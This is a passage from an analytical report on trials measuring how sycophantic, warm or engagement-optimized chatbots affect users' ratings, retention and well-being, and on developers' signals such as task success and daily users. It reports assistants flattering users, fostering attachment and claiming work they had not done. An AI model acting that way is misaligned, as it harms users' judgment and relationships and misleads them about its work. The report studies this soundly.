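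## Trials that follow chatbot users over time

Since 2025, researchers have published five sets of experiments that randomly assign people to different kinds of chatbot conversation and measure the effects. Four followed people for two to four weeks. The fifth covers only one conversation, but it is the most direct test of how flattery affects people's desire to use the chatbot again.

### One conversation with an agreeable assistant

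Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel where members of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that took either their side or the forum's. In the third, 800 people talked with an assistant for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title, hidden instructions required one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

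Participants rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and rated their own likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 13% higher. These percentages compare average ratings, so the second doesn't mean that 13% more people would return. In the live conversations, intention to return differed by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

The agreeing replies also made people less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior. Willingness fell by 28% and 21% in the imagined quarrels and by 10% in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a disagreeing reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. Approval and intention to return both favored the agreeable assistant, so a developer relying on those two measures would have missed this effect.

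Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with condemnation, so some of the preference for agreement may come from a dislike of being told off. They had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in total. In one, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabeled assistants and chose which they would most like to continue with. One assistant was sycophantic, one was neutral, and one challenged the user's views. People chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

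People who chose the assistant that agreed with them tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People therefore preferred agreement even when a neutral assistant was available. However, they chose after only three exchanges with each assistant.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues' main study tested whether the appeal of sycophancy lasts. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support could harm the user in such cases.

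People who used the sycophantic assistant felt more understood by it than people who used the neutral one did, and the difference grew over the three weeks, even though neither assistant remembered earlier conversations. They also found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask the assistant for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

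People in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real-world social contact, rating it 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The 0.19-point difference is equivalent to about one person in five answering one point lower. Both groups spent as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the assistant changed the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the assistant, while the gap in the sycophantic group was 0.13 points.

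This result needs some caution because the researchers classed the measure as exploratory, though they had planned it in advance. The group without an assistant answered only the first and last surveys, and the published comparison is with the neutral assistant, so it's unclear whether the sycophantic assistant made people less satisfied or the neutral one made them more satisfied. A separate study found a similar effect after a single conversation. People who had talked to the sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem.

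### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a person with an addiction can want something more while enjoying it less. Momentary approval is closer to liking, and retention to wanting.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether approval ratings and user retention moved together when a model acted like a friend to its users, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In their main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to its internal activity to push its behavior in one direction. Adding the vector made the model joke, claim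 to have feelings and show personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. A multiplier between −1 and +1 set the vector's direction and strength.

Seeking a relationship is distinct from sycophancy but connected to it. In a separate test, the model's average sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% when the researchers raised the multiplier from −1.5 to +1.5.

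After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19. At those rates, the lead would disappear after about 12 more sessions, but the trial ended before then. People never rated the relationship-seeking models as clearly more helpful.

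Wanting did not decline in the same way. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. These ratings averaged 6 points higher for the relationship-seeking models. They rose over the month for all models, but faster for the relationship-seeking ones. After four weeks, people who had used the relationship-seeking models also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. In a parallel study, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and using a relationship-seeking model had no detectable effect on that likelihood a month later.

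Across groups, liking and wanting moved in opposite directions, but individuals varied. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 23% came to want the assistant more while liking it less, and 14% came to like it more while wanting it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would come to want the assistant more while liking it less. For people who also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, the estimate was one in 11.

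These shares are less precise than they look because they reflect only whether each person's trend went up or down, so a tiny change can put someone in a different category. The average rise in sadness also came mainly from the last week, when participants were about to lose the daily conversations. The 6-point difference between the groups is better evidence, since the conversations were ending for everyone.

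The researchers also tested attachment through behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the assistant, which took extra time, and finishing immediately. Overall, 44% said goodbye. The rates for relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models did not differ significantly on average, partly because many people said goodbye even to the coldest model. The results therefore only weakly support what participants said about their feelings.

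A dose multiplier of 0.5 produced the highest ratings and the most attachment, while the full dose put people off. The researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on the same scale and placed the median 2025 model at about 0.28. A developer who kept making a model warmer until ratings stopped improving would therefore end up near the dose that creates the most attachment.

### Advice that people follow

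If people want an assistant because it improves their lives, their measured well-being should improve. Kirk and colleagues found no clear difference in emotional or social health between users of warm and cold models after four weeks. The estimate for emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Even the top of that range is below the 0.06 that Allcott and colleagues measured when people left Facebook, although the questionnaires differed. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm model, but this advantage also shrank over the month.

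In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after a single longer conversation. Most of the 2,302 UK participants spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed the assistant's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. Most people followed it even when the problem was serious or the action was hard to reverse. However, *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized models, cites an experiment in which people seldom followed moral advice that came with bad reasons.

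The advice had no detectable lasting effect on well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but there was no difference at the follow-up. In both groups, people who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, possibly because they were already more ready to change something in their lives.

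Luettgau and colleagues compared two kinds of conversation, so their main result shows only that one was no better than the other. Two to three weeks is also too short to judge many decisions. The trial does show how much an assistant can influence people without visibly improving their well-being, and it suggests that people's willingness to follow advice is poor evidence that the advice is good.

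An assistant designed to improve well-being may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial of Flourish, a well-being app, among university students. Loneliness and sense of belonging changed more favorably among students assigned to the app, though the effects were very small (standardized coefficients of 0.03 and 0.04). The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, even those who hardly used it. The lack of benefit in the other trials therefore doesn't necessarily apply to all chatbots.

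### Longer conversations and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial closest to ordinary use of a commercial assistant. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to a personal topic each day, an impersonal topic each day or a free choice of topic.

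The randomized comparison shows that the engaging voice increased use. People assigned that voice spent 6.16 minutes a day with ChatGPT, 42% more than the 4.35 minutes for people assigned text. The trial can't show whether using ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall, because no group went without it. Average loneliness and time spent socializing both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the time of year could explain both declines.

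The results for the different voices are harder to interpret. At equal daily use, people with either voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than people who used text. But the voice affected how long people talked, so comparing people with equal daily use loses the benefit of random assignment. Someone who types to ChatGPT for ten minutes a day may have been keener on it from the start than someone who talks to the engaging voice for as long. Comparing the groups without adjusting for daily use would show the total effect of the voice, including the effect of the extra minutes.

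The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and socializing less with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign participants to long or short use. Adjusting for starting scores can't account for events during the month, such as a partner moving out, that make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT. Long conversations may instead have replaced time with friends, and Fang and colleagues' data can't separate the two explanations.

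The table compares the five sets of results. For Ibrahim and colleagues, it combines the three-week study with the separate choice experiment.

| Trial | Design and length | Liking | Wish to return, or use | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 2,405 people; agreeing or disagreeing replies; one occasion | Quality rated 9–15% higher for agreement | Stated likelihood of return 13% higher | Willingness to repair a conflict 10–28% lower |
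| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 people; sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no assistant; three weeks | Sycophantic assistant felt more understanding and helpful | 54.6% of 500 other people chose to continue with it | Social satisfaction 5.51 against 5.70; no difference in mood-related well-being between assistants |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 people; five levels of relationship-seeking; four weeks | Lead of warm models fell from 11 points to 4 | More sadness at parting; more interest in future AI companionship | No clear difference |
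| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 people; personal advice or hobbies; one conversation, follow-up after two to three weeks | Personal advice felt no more valuable than talk about hobbies | Return not reported; 75.6% followed the advice, against 59.5% | Slightly lower at first, no difference later |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people; text or one of two voices, three kinds of topic; four weeks | Not compared here | 6.16 minutes a day with engaging voice, 4.35 with text | Heavier users lonelier, but only as a correlation |

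### Assigned conversations and free choices

None of these trials measured whether people choose to return to a chatbot. In four of them, researchers told participants when to talk to a chatbot and for how long, and most participants completed the schedule. Kirk and colleagues paid participants an hourly wage and a bonus for each completed week, and 91% of those who started were still taking part at the end. Someone who would have deleted a tiresome chatbot at home would probably have kept talking to it in the trial.

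This helps in measuring welfare, because the results include people who would otherwise have left. But it means that the evidence on whether people would return consists of their intentions and feelings. People often don't do what they say they will, and someone who is sad when the conversations end may not think of them again a few days later.

The trials also studied light use. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial talked for five to ten minutes a session, and the heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged under 28 minutes a day. The trials provide little evidence about the few people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day, like those Hill and Valentino-DeVries described.

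The measured effects are mostly small, but in a product with hundreds of millions of users, a small average loss in social satisfaction could still matter if it is real and lasts. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the effect would grow or fade. Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B and the other four teams used GPT-4o, both fairly old models, so newer assistants might behave differently even with the same instructions.

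The topics may matter more than the age of the models. Most of the conversations were about personal problems, everyday reflections or politics, and none of the trials assigned people to write code or finish a report with the assistant's help. Saving an hour a day at work is a good reason to return to an assistant, but these trials would not have captured it, so their results cast doubt on retention mainly as a signal of good personal advice.

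### Would retention have corrected the ratings?

Retention can correct the faults of approval ratings only if users gradually stop using an assistant that pleased them at first but served them badly. The trials offer little sign of this for personal advice. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the replies that people rated more highly also made them more inclined to return. Similarly, real Claude users gave above-average approval to conversations that risked misleading them. After three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people still felt better understood by the sycophantic assistant than by the neutral one.

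Kirk and colleagues found that the warm models lost most of their lead in the ratings as people got to know them, while signs of attachment grew stronger. A developer who asked for the same rating again in the fourth week would have learned that first impressions had exaggerated the appeal of warmth. A developer who counted returning users might have concluded that first impressions had understated it, if people act on attachment when they aren't being paid to take part.

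In most of the comparisons, the assistant that people wanted more left their well-being about the same. The wish to return therefore seems to be uninformative about well-being, and the evidence doesn't show that high retention is generally a sign of harm. The exceptions are willingness to repair conflicts and satisfaction with other people, which were both lower with the assistant that users preferred.

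Researchers could test retention directly by extending a trial of this kind. After payments end, they could give each participant free access to the assigned assistant for another three months, record who comes back, and keep surveying everyone, including those who don't. If people gradually left the sycophantic version for other assistants or for their friends, retention would be a more reliable signal of quality than these trials suggest.

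## Task success and reported satisfaction as alternatives

Someone who asks an assistant to fix a program wants it to run, and a developer can check whether it does without asking if the user liked the answer or waiting to see if they come back. Task success therefore seems to avoid the faults of both approval and retention. Developers can measure task success by checking the outcome, having a model read the transcript, or asking the user.

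Outcomes are easiest to check for code. A test runs a program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one, and it can be reused with almost no effort. But a test covers only what its author thought of. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) mentions early evidence that AI agents working alone could often write the core of a requested change correctly, but typically failed to meet the project's requirements for documentation, tests or style. Rewarding a model only for making the core work would not encourage it to meet those requirements.

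A customer-service team can measure task success by counting closed cases, but if its software closes a case after a week of silence, a customer who gave up counts the same as one who got a refund. Checking the company's records is safer than relying on customers' reports, since Kongsilp's simulated customers sincerely thanked the assistant for work it hadn't done.

| Measure | Main cost | How it fails |
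|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | Writing the tests | Misses whatever no test covers |
| Code still there later | Tracking edits, waiting | Counts a useful draft that the programmer rewrote as a failure |
| Case closed | Access to company records | Counts people who gave up |
| Model labels the transcript | Computing, human checks, users' privacy | Sees the user's words, not the result |
| Survey | Users' time, sometimes payment | Few people reply, and they may not know the answer |
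| Randomized trial | Paying people for weeks of work | Small samples; people avoid working without AI |

### Accepted code and surviving code

The first large comparison of these measures for an AI coding tool came from GitHub, whose Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, matched four weeks of usage records with survey answers from 2,047 users. All the researchers worked at GitHub. They compared two kinds of measure:

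acceptance rate = suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown

persistence rate = accepted suggestions still unchanged after a set time ÷ suggestions accepted

The average user saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504, or 27%. After ten minutes, 241 of those 504 were unchanged, a persistence rate of 48%. The rate rises to 76% if suggestions with only limited edits also count.

The survey asked users how much they agreed with 12 statements, including that they completed tasks faster with Copilot. The acceptance rate had a correlation of 0.24 with users' average answers, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation in them. The ten-minute persistence rate was not correlated with those averages. This surprised Ziegler and colleagues, but they reasoned that a suggestion can be a useful template even if the programmer rewrites most of it.

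That is plausible, but the researchers were trying to predict how productive people felt. Accepting a suggestion is a kind of momentary approval, so the study mostly shows that people who approve of more suggestions also say they like the tool more. The researchers acknowledge this problem and cite a small experiment in which participants liked Copilot even though it had no measurable effect on how long tasks took. Ten minutes is also too short for most bugs to surface.

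One argument against optimizing the acceptance rate is that the developer of a coding assistant could raise it by cutting every suggestion in half. Suppose a programmer sees ten suggestions and accepts three, a rate of 30%. If each suggestion is split in two, the programmer accepts both halves of the three good ones, rejects the first half of the other seven, and never sees their second halves. The rate rises to 6 ÷ 13, or 46%, but the programmer gets the same code.

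### Developers who felt faster

Becker and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measured how long tasks took instead of whether users approved of the AI. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers listed the tasks first, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each one. Defining the tasks in advance matters because AI can inflate counts of code or finished changes, for instance by making code wordier, without anyone getting more done.

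The result is the percentage change in time:

change = average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI − 1

Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The programmers logged the measured times themselves, so they had not simply lost track of the hours. They were also fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they couldn't judge the difference AI made, since nobody did the same task both with and without it. They were free to leave the AI switched off, and would presumably have used it less if they had noticed it slowing them down.

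Several things seem to have caused the slowdown. The programmers had knowledge of their projects that the model lacked, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's outputs, often after spending time checking them.

Even so, 69% of the programmers went on using Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial, after it ended. Cursor's makers would have seen good retention and satisfied users. Becker and colleagues doubt that people stayed only because they misjudged their speed, and some participants said that working with AI took less effort. If so, retention reflected a real benefit that didn't show up in completion times. The tool's popularity would still have misled an employer who bought it to save time.

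### A trial that people no longer want to join

These results are now old. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers. For the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

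METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but considers its own data very weak evidence of how much. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some people also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while waiting, which made it hard to measure how long any one task took.

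One participant described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Suppose a programmer has one such task and nine two-hour tasks that AI shortens by only 5%. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 19.1 with it, a saving of about half. If the programmer leaves the large task out of the trial, the recorded saving is 5%. METR therefore regards its estimates as a likely lower bound.

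The deactivation experiments had a similar difficulty, since the people with the most to lose from leaving Facebook probably never enrolled in them. A tool's effects are therefore hardest to measure for the people who most want to keep it.

METR is changing its methods. It might run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, or give programmers fixed tasks instead of letting them choose. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for every task or for none. Programmers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and a trial of the same size would be less able to detect an effect.

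Measuring one person's time also misses extra work for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data that Faros AI, a vendor, collected from 22,000 programmers. By May 2026, individual gains had persisted, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per programmer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. These figures come from ordinary work, not a randomized trial, so other changes at the companies may explain part of the increase. Still, the figures suggest that a finished task can leave work for someone else.

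### Asking a model to read the transcript

Most conversations have no test that shows whether the task succeeded. A developer can instead have a language model read them and judge whether the user got what they wanted. This is cheap enough to do for a million conversations and doesn't require surveying users.

In OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message and label the exchange good, bad or unknown. Good labels were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

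The researchers checked the labels against human judgments of 149 messages from a public collection. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The model's kappa against the humans' most common answer was 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.14 means agreeing 57% of the time. The humans' kappa against one another was only 0.20, so the low agreement is not only due to the model. People often don't reveal in their next message whether an answer helped. By comparison, the model scored 0.83 at recognizing whether a message concerned work.

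Chatterji and colleagues also compared the labels with thumbs ratings on about 60,000 answers. Good labels outnumbered bad ones by 9.5 to one after a thumbs-up, but the two were about equally common after a thumbs-down, so many answers that users had rated badly were still labeled good. Because 86% of the ratings were thumbs-up, these ratios imply that more than half of the bad labels went to answers that users had rated well. The labels therefore give some information about approval on average, but very little about any single conversation.

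They provide even less evidence about retention. Users who had signed up in the same quarter sent more messages over time, and the share of good labels also rose. But the message count is an average over people who were active that week, so it excludes anyone who had quit and can't show whether the satisfied users were the ones who came back.

Comparing topics is also risky. Self-expression (small talk, personal reflection and role play) had more than seven good labels for every bad one, while technical help (programming, calculation and data analysis) had 2.7. ChatGPT may be better at conversation than at programming, but it is at least as likely that users complain more about code because they can see when it fails.

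### A health coach whose tools worked

Task success and user satisfaction can also diverge within a single product. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) studied an AI health coach that could search the web, run code on data from users' phones and watches, and email reminders. Seven students used it and rated 280 of its answers from one to five stars. The objective score counted each tool use as +1 if it worked and −1 if it failed, and added a small amount for things like clear, quick answers.

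The researchers then used the existing logs to estimate what would have happened if the coach had always used a tool or never used one. They gave more weight to the moments when the coach happened to act as each policy required. The table shows the estimated effect of always using a tool instead of never, for users grouped by their understanding of health information and their confidence in handling difficulties. Satisfaction is in standard deviations.

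| Health knowledge | Confidence | Objective score | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

In two of the four groups, tools raised the objective score and lowered satisfaction. They improved both in one group and worsened both in the other. The average objective score across all users fell from 0.328 to 0.229.

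With seven students in four groups, at least one group had a single member, so these numbers only illustrate a possible pattern. The raw ratings suggest why it might occur. Answers that used a tool successfully averaged 4.08 stars, compared with 4.38 for answers that used none. Waiting may partly explain the difference, since answers that took more than 30 seconds got lower ratings than those that took under ten. The questions that required a tool may also have been harder.

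The objective score is also a proxy. The code tool counted as a success if it ran and produced a table or a properly labeled chart, whether or not it helped the student sleep better or exercise more. The student who gave that answer two stars may have been right that it didn't help.

### What surveys can recover

Researchers can use surveys to ask about this kind of help, which no log records. The weaknesses of surveys are clearest in work on coding tools, where other evidence exists. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower figures when asked how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and two times depending on the wording. METR expected such a gap because people use AI for tasks that would otherwise not be worth doing, such as building an interactive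 dashboard for data that hardly needs one.

About 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied. Suppose 200 of a product's 1,000 users are delighted and 800 are indifferent. If 5% of the delighted users and 1% of the others respond to a survey, it gets ten delighted answers and eight indifferent ones. Delighted users then make up 56% of respondents but only 20% of all users. Inviting a random sample, as YouTube does for its video surveys, doesn't remove this bias, because the people invited still choose whether to answer.

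Memory is unreliable too. METR's respondents recalled that in March 2025, AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's first trial, which was running at that time, found that AI slowed programmers down. The two groups did different work and the trial measured speed rather than value, so the recollection isn't necessarily wrong, but nobody can check it now.

Mood also affects answers. Someone who has had a bad afternoon may score everything they used that day lower. Such a mood can soon pass, as the slight dip after personal conversations did in Luettgau and colleagues' trial.

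The most serious weakness is that many surveys ask people how much AI has helped them, which they can't know because they can only imagine the same month without it. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

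Waiting longer before asking doesn't solve this. The programmers in that trial lowered their estimate only from 24% to 20% after weeks of experience. A delayed survey helps when it asks about a result that has since become visible. A person who used an assistant for a tax return can report a year later whether the tax office rejected it. Someone who used one for a job application can report whether they sent it and got an interview, but not how much the assistant improved their chances.

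If a developer randomly assigns people to two versions of the assistant, it can ask both groups the same factual questions and compare the answers, without asking anyone to imagine using the other version. Both groups must include people who have stopped using the product. Where a trial is impossible, METR recommends asking managers, who may judge an employee's output more realistically than the employee does. METR also hopes to survey the same people again to check their forecast of a 2.5-fold gain by March 2027.

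### Where no one can check

Task success is a strong signal when the result appears quickly and someone can check it against the request, as in programming, calculation and data analysis. Together, these made up 7.6% of ChatGPT messages in Chatterji and colleagues' sample. The share is probably higher in products for companies and programmers, which the sample leaves out. Writing and factual questions are partly checkable. For example, an editor can confirm that a translation is accurate, but not that a wedding speech will amuse the guests.

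Practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, and much of it is harder to judge. The results of advice come late, and good advice can turn out badly. If the user who wanted to quit tomorrow follows sensible advice to stay, the company may still lay them off a month later. A developer can instead check parts of the answer, such as whether it stated the notice period correctly and whether the assistant asked about savings before recommending anything. Experts can judge those parts without knowing the outcome, but they are expensive and may disagree about what a good adviser would have said.

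When people use an assistant for companionship, there is often no task apart from the conversation. Someone who wants company gets it from any assistant that keeps replying, so measuring task success means measuring engagement again. Asking users whether they feel understood doesn't help much either, because sycophancy raises that score too. A developer would need to know how users' lives are going outside the product, which the longer trials were meant to measure.

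A single model serves all these purposes, and a good score on one is weak evidence of how well it serves the others. OpenAI kept GG, the earlier GPT-4o version, despite its sycophancy, for its gains in math, science and coding, the subjects where success is easiest to check.

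## Which signals AI developers say they optimize and which they use

GG is unusual because outsiders rarely learn which signals a developer acts on. A few developers have published their methods, along with results that others can at least check for consistency. More often, outsiders have only a company statement, and the company decides what to leave out. Journalists have also learned of goals that companies never announced, mostly from unnamed employees, but readers can't tell how much those employees saw.

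### Meta's published loop

In the fullest published account, Nie and colleagues say their goal is to increase the breadth and depth of engagement with Meta's AI characters, and they describe how they pursued it through 15 versions of a model.

After the public launch, each round began with users' conversations with the current version. The engineers filtered these for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and capped each character's share of the sample at 3%. At least 10% of the sample had to be opening exchanges, because the team considered first impressions critical. Annotators ranked pairs of answers by how engaging they were, and reward models learned to predict the rankings. The engineers trained the next chat model to score well on those reward models and then ran an A/B test against the version in use. Once released, the new model produced the conversations for the next round.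 Training on prompts from the latest model's conversations gave 10.6% more depth than training on prompts from earlier versions.

The largest gains from a single public version were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The two measures can reveal different kinds of success. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%, while version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. If the share of users who engaged at all stayed the same, dividing one ratio by the other gives the change in engagement per active period:

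version 11: 1.182 ÷ 1.0447 ≈ 1.13

version 14: 1.112 ÷ 1.088 ≈ 1.02

On that assumption, version 11 mainly increased how much people did per visit, while version 14 mainly increased how often they visited. Bing counted visits instead of queries because it expected satisfied users to return. By that reasoning, version 14's gain is the better sign of quality.

All these tests lasted seven days, the longest period over which Meta measured a model's effect. Engagement also rose over the nine months after the launch, but Nie and colleagues caution that new models were not the only cause. A week is too short to tell lasting value from novelty. For example, version 9 let users ask a character for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7%. Version 10, which began sending unrequested pictures and included other improvements, added another 2.1%. The tests don't show whether users still enjoyed the pictures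 a month later.

The A/B test can expose a model that has only learned to score well on the reward model, as it did with version 12, but no part of the loop checks engagement in the same way. The engineers say the product centers on entertainment, social connection and well-being, yet none of the main metrics they list measures users' well-being or the model's sycophancy. They also track the share of answers with a positive tone and count its rise from about 45% to 60% as an improvement, although a sycophantic model would also score well on that measure.

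Version 7 was worse at other skills than the model Meta started from. Its score fell from 68.0% to 50.5% on a test of difficult math problems, and from 86.0% to 66.6% on a programming test. The engineers accepted these losses because people don't use the characters mainly for math or code. The paper is strong evidence of what Meta optimized, since a company has little reason to invent a goal that critics will dislike. The paper is weaker evidence of the size of the gains, because it doesn't specify whether depth counts messages, minutes or something else.

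### Longer conversations, fewer returns

Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters, had published its own method three years earlier. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) write that companies often want to maximize retention, but that it is slow and expensive to measure. They looked for faster signals to use instead.

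The researchers' chatbot wrote four answers to each message, and the user saw the one that a reward model scored highest. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another predicted whether the user would accept the answer without pressing a button to get a different one, and a third predicted whether both would happen. For 30 days, the researchers compared new users in each reward model's group with new users whose chatbot had no reward model.

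| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A developer who judged the models by conversation length would have chosen the one that did least for retention. Random error could explain part of the difference, since each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points. Still, the result fits with records of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that the tenth of Zo users with the longest conversations returned for fewer conversations. The Zo finding is only a correlation, whereas Chai assigned its models at random.

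Irvine and colleagues also tried star ratings. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84.3% of the answers they rated. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which could be due to chance, while one that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. The ratings seem to have helped identify bad answers but not the best ones.

The study is old, its model is tiny by current standards, and the published text still has a placeholder X where some numbers should be. But it followed users for 30 days, more than four times as long as Meta's tests. Like Meta's engineers, Irvine and colleagues did not report whether the users were better off.

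### What OpenAI states and what employees report

OpenAI has not published an account of its training as detailed as Meta's. In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. It also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. On the same day, it began suggesting breaks to people in long sessions, which probably reduces time spent if it has any effect.

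Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had already hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Some colleagues objected because they didn't see why usage mattered.

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The goals listed in a linked memo included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

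This goal contradicts the August statement less than it may seem. Someone who gets an answer in two minutes adds as much to a count of daily users as someone who stays for three hours, so OpenAI could pursue the goal without trying to increase time spent. Suppose 700 million people use ChatGPT each week, on three days on average, which makes 300 million users on an average day. To gain 5%, OpenAI could attract 35 million more weekly users with the same habits, or get its existing users to open the app more often, on 3.15 days a week instead of three. The count wouldn't show why those users came back more often.

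Task completion comes first in the August statement, but no report describes a numerical target for it. The memo may have included one, since it had other goals that the *Times* did not describe. Task completion would be hard to measure, as Chatterji and colleagues found when they tried to infer satisfaction from users' next messages. Daily users are much easier to count, and a measurable goal is more likely to affect what a company's staff do.

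### User signals after the sycophancy episode

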